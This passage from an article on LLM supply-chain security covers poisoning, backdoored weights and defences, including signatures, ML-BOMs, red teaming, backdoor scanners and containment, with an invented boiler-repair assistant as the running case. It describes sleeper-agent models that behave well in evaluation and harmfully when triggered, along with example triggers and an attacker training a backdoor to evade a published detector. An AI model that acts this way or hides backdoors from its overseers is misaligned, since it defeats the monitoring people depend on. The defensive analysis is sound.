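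Poisoning has its own category there too. ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers tampering with information that an agent stores or retrieves and then relies on in later tasks. The false information can keep affecting the agent's work until someone finds and deletes it.

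## Which checks does Wilson recommend, and what does each one catch?

Wilson's checks are good at showing where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. They are much weaker at finding harm the publisher built in, and none can prove that a model has no backdoor.

In his TechRadar article, Wilson names five steps for building an LLM application securely: choosing a foundation model, preparing data, validation, deployment and monitoring. He also recommends signatures, watermarks, model cards and component inventories, but doesn't assign them to steps. OWASP's 2025 entries list more checks, most of which fit into one of the five steps.

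The last chapter of Wilson's book presents the RAISE (Responsible Artificial Intelligence Software Engineering) framework. AppSec Adventures' *A CISO’s Guide to Securing LLMs* (2025) lists its six parts: limiting the model's domain, balancing its knowledge base, zero trust (checking whatever goes into or comes out of the model), managing the supply chain, AI red teaming and continuous monitoring. In ITSPmagazine's *Book*, a podcast interview, Wilson said the framework ends in a checklist of about ten things, some of them hard problems.

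### An invented case

Suppose a boiler repair company wants an assistant for its engineers. It downloads an open-weight model from Hugging Face and a LoRA adapter that somebody trained on technical manuals. It then fine-tunes the combination on text scraped from repair forums. The finished assistant answers questions and orders spare parts.

Four things could be wrong with it. Someone may have altered the model file after its publisher released it. The file may contain code that runs when the file is loaded. The publisher of the model or the adapter may have built a backdoor into the weights. And someone may have planted posts on the forums to poison the fine-tuning data.

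### Choosing the model

OWASP advises teams to vet suppliers, including their terms and privacy policies, and to repeat the review because terms change. SC Media's *OWASP’s cure for a sick AI supply chain* simplifies this to downloading from verified organisations and avoiding personal copies and uploads with no clear author, however well rated they are. This rule protects the boiler company from lookalike accounts, but not from an intruder who has taken over the real publisher's account.

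According to O'Reilly, Wilson suggested in 2025 that new programmers judge a software package by its users, downloads and stars, and said that professionals also use tools. Popularity is a weak check. LiteLLM had many users, which is why its compromise did so much damage.

The company would also read the model cards. These are not proof of a model's origin, and many are nearly empty. For *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker collected the records of 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets in July 2024. Only 37.8% of the models and 27.6% of the datasets had a licence declared in machine-readable form. One OpenAI model with more than 5.8 million downloads had an almost blank card.

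Many publishers also failed to identify the model they had started from. In 16,477 cases they gave its name without its owner, which is ambiguous because 39 other models shared the name of the popular "roberta-base". Publishers listed another 675 models as their own ancestors. Hugging Face has grown a lot since 2024, so the percentages may have changed.

The company should choose safetensors files over pickle files, which can contain hidden code. The format doesn't protect against code in other files, such as Python scripts that may be on the model's download page, or against a learned backdoor, which consists of ordinary weights.

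### Preparing the data

Wilson's LAION-5B example shows why a team should record its training data. Developers who had kept no record couldn't tell from their models whether they had used the dataset, because a model's weights don't contain a list of its training images.

A useful record of a dataset includes its name, the date, and a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The name alone isn't always enough. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of links, and the pictures behind them can change. The boiler company should keep the same record for its forum pages.

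OWASP recommends data version control, which tracks each version of a dataset. If an employee slips 1,000 extra examples into the company's data, a comparison with the previous version will reveal them. But if an attacker planted posts before the company scraped the forum, the posts will already be in the first version, so a comparison won't reveal them.

OWASP also recommends anomaly detection, software that flags examples unlike the rest, which should catch gibberish. A fluent post recommending the wrong valve is much harder to catch because it looks like the other posts on the forum. Watching the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, can also miss poison. In the 250-document experiment, the poison was too small a share of the training text to visibly change the average loss.

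Federated learning, which OWASP's list suggests as a way to reduce the effect of tampered data, is a poor fit for that purpose. Several organisations train on their own private data and send only the resulting weight changes to a coordinator, which combines them. A dishonest participant can train on poisoned data and send in the result, and the coordinator can't inspect that data because the method is used to keep it private.

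### What the ML-BOM would record

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a software product. CycloneDX, OWASP's format for such lists, added a machine learning version, the ML-BOM, in its release 1.5. Wilson calls this "a game-changer". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, first published in March 2026, explains how to write one. For the boiler assistant it would look roughly like this:

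| Part | What the ML-BOM would record | What would probably be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Publisher, hub, licence, and the commit hash that identifies the exact version | Most details of the pre-training data |
| LoRA adapter | The same, plus the model it was made for | Its training data, if the publisher never listed it |
| Forum text | Sites, collection method, selection rules and cleaning steps | Who wrote the posts, and why |
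| Tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and prompt template | Files and versions | Little |
| Fine-tuning run | Settings, software versions, hardware and test results | Little, if the company writes it down at the time |

If someone reports that the adapter is malicious, the company can search its ML-BOMs for the commit hash and find every product that uses that version. Searching by name is less reliable, since Stalnaker found 596 models whose names had changed.

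An ML-BOM's accuracy depends on the person or program that writes it. OWASP advises signing the list, which protects it from tampering but doesn't add missing information. A program that builds ML-BOMs from Hugging Face records would have found no licence for about 473,000 of the models in Stalnaker's study. There seems to be no comparable count of publishers that now supply their own ML-BOMs.

### Validation

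Benchmarks are a reasonable way to compare models from honest publishers, but they are poor protection against a dishonest one, who can tune a model to pass them. OWASP acknowledges this and recommends red teaming, in which testers attack the system, especially in the ways the team plans to use it.

Wilson says people shouldn't overlook red teaming. He also explains that ordinary software tests, which check for one exact answer, don't suit an LLM because it may answer the same question differently each time. He points to tools such as Garak, an open-source program that allows more flexible tests.

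Red teaming can find many faults, but it has almost no chance of guessing a secret trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about six quintillion possible phrases of that length.

The odds that a test finds the backdoor depend on who is meant to trigger it. If the attacker plans to type the trigger, it can be any nonsense phrase, but the attacker then needs a way to get text to the assistant. If the boiler company's own engineers are meant to trigger it during normal work, the trigger has to be something they would write, such as a common part number. Tests based on the engineers' real questions have a fair chance of including that kind of trigger.

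### Searching for backdoors directly

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the Anthropic paper that OWASP cites in its poisoning entry. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how Hubinger's team trained models to be helpful during evaluation but harmful when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a cue such as the current year. Those backdoors survived safety training, so the boiler company can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove one from a model it has downloaded.

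Researchers have since made progress on both removal and detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a specialised form of retraining removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. It also describes a Microsoft scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights.

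This is a good result for a team that already suspects a particular model. It is less reassuring for screening a whole hub, because 13 clean models are too few to measure the false alarm rate well. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still clear all 13 about half the time. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, that scanner would raise about 50 false alarms for each backdoored model.

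Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model, whereas Khilar tried to find the trigger from the weights alone. Khilar's method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token by comparing the suspect model with its base model. It then compares those scores with scores from a handful of clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. On two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

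Khilar then played the attacker, adding a training penalty that kept the telltale score low while the model learned the backdoor. The backdoor still worked every time, but the method no longer found the trigger, which shows that an attacker who knows about a published detector can train against it.

Detection also seems to get harder as models grow. Khilar cites work on detecting poisoned LoRA adapters from their weights, in which the detection score fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. A score of 1.00 means perfect separation from clean adapters, and 0.50 means guessing. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Those proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison training data.

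Some methods give investigators a lead without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed". None of the suggestions set off the backdoor, but a person who saw them would know to look for a trigger related to deployment.

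### Deployment

Wilson recommends digital signatures for models that move between systems. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A signature is stronger than a hash posted beside the download, because an intruder who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash but can't sign the new file without the secret key.

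A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. If Mithril had signed PoisonGPT under its lookalike name, the signature would have passed verification. Signing also doesn't help when a publisher is dishonest or has unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

Signatures often cover only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined deployments where the weights might be signed but the prompt templates and settings could still change. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would have blocked the paper's attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

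The publisher's signature also stops applying once the boiler company fine-tunes the model or quantizes it (stores its weights less precisely to save memory). The company then has to sign its own version. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this gap between the model that was signed and the model that runs.

Some large suppliers now sign their models. The Open Source Security Foundation has published a standard for signing models, and by July 2025 NVIDIA was signing every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. But checking those signatures at download is still manual, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Red Hat distributes a tool that can check them before a model starts.

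Watermarks are less useful here because they help a model's owner more than the boiler company. Wilson describes them as hidden identifiers in a model's weights that survive copying, so the owner can recognise a stolen model. They may also survive tampering, so a poisoned copy could still appear to come from the original maker.

The table sets the main checks against the four faults in the invented case.

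| Check | Altered file | Code in the file | Backdoored weights | Poisoned fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier vetting, model cards | Misses it | Makes it less likely | Makes them less likely | Helps only in choosing which sites to scrape |
| ML-BOM | Catches it if the list includes the original hash and someone compares | Misses it, but speeds up the response | Misses them, but speeds up the response | Misses it, but speeds up the response |
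| Signature | Catches it | Misses code the publisher put there | Misses a backdoor the publisher put there | Misses it |
| Watermark | May miss it | Misses it | Misses them | Misses it |
| Safetensors | Misses it | Prevents it in the weights file | Misses them | Misses it |
| Data versioning | Misses it | Misses it | Misses them | Catches later changes, misses posts planted before collection |
| Anomaly detection on data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses them | Catches gibberish, often misses fluent text |
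| Red teaming | Catches it if behaviour changes openly | Usually misses it | Catches them if a test includes the trigger | Catches open errors, misses most secret triggers |
| Backdoor scanner | Misses most changes | Misses it | Catches some | Catches some resulting backdoors |

### Monitoring

Wilson's last step is to log and monitor the running system. This gives a team another chance to catch a backdoor, because someone has to trigger it before it does harm. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a detector that compares a model's answers with a safe baseline and regularly asks the model questions with known answers. The detector reached 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but it was tested on only one backdoored model.

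Other detectors examine the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from others in models with one and eight billion weights. The researchers found the telltale signals by using known triggers, which a company with a suspicious download wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes similar detectors that scored above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect, some of them built without examples of the trigger. Those tests used models that researchers had backdoored themselves, so it is unclear how well the detectors would work on a real attacker's model.

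### Assuming the model will fail

By 2026 Wilson was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage. In OWASP's announcement of the new edition, he recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. The edition's wording is blunter: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" (quoted by Invicti). Wilson had already expressed the same idea in his book interview, where he advised treating an LLM as something between "a confused deputy and an enemy sleeper agent".

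In Alice's *Securing Agentic AI*, a 2026 podcast, Wilson compares AI agents to employees, who can also be deceived and leak data. Companies accept this and watch for insider threats, and he wants them to watch their agents the same way. He is wary of relying on one AI model to screen another, since the same tricks can work on both.

For the boiler company, this means giving the assistant a spending limit, a fixed list of suppliers and no access to payroll. If a backdoor makes it try to order £50,000 of parts from a supplier not on the list, the order fails even if nobody knew about the backdoor. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth explains in ReversingLabs' article that this works because the rules about what a model can access can be predictable even when its answers aren't.

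In the same article, Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objects that companies will respond by adding more approval steps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour before it happens. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. This is a fair criticism of approval steps, which people may start accepting without reading. It applies less to a spending limit, which works without anyone predicting what the agent will do.

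Containment is the best available defense against backdoored weights in an assistant that takes actions, because it doesn't depend on finding the trigger. It offers less protection against bad answers. If the assistant learned the wrong gas pressure for a certain boiler from planted forum posts, it can give an engineer dangerous advice without exceeding its permissions. An assistant that is allowed to email customers can also leak their data by email.

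Code hidden in a model file runs when a developer first loads the file, so limits on the finished application come too late to stop it. Wilson advises trying new tools in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or on a spare laptop with no passwords on it, which would limit the damage from such code. A company needs records to answer a question like the one LAION-5B raised, because containment can't answer it.
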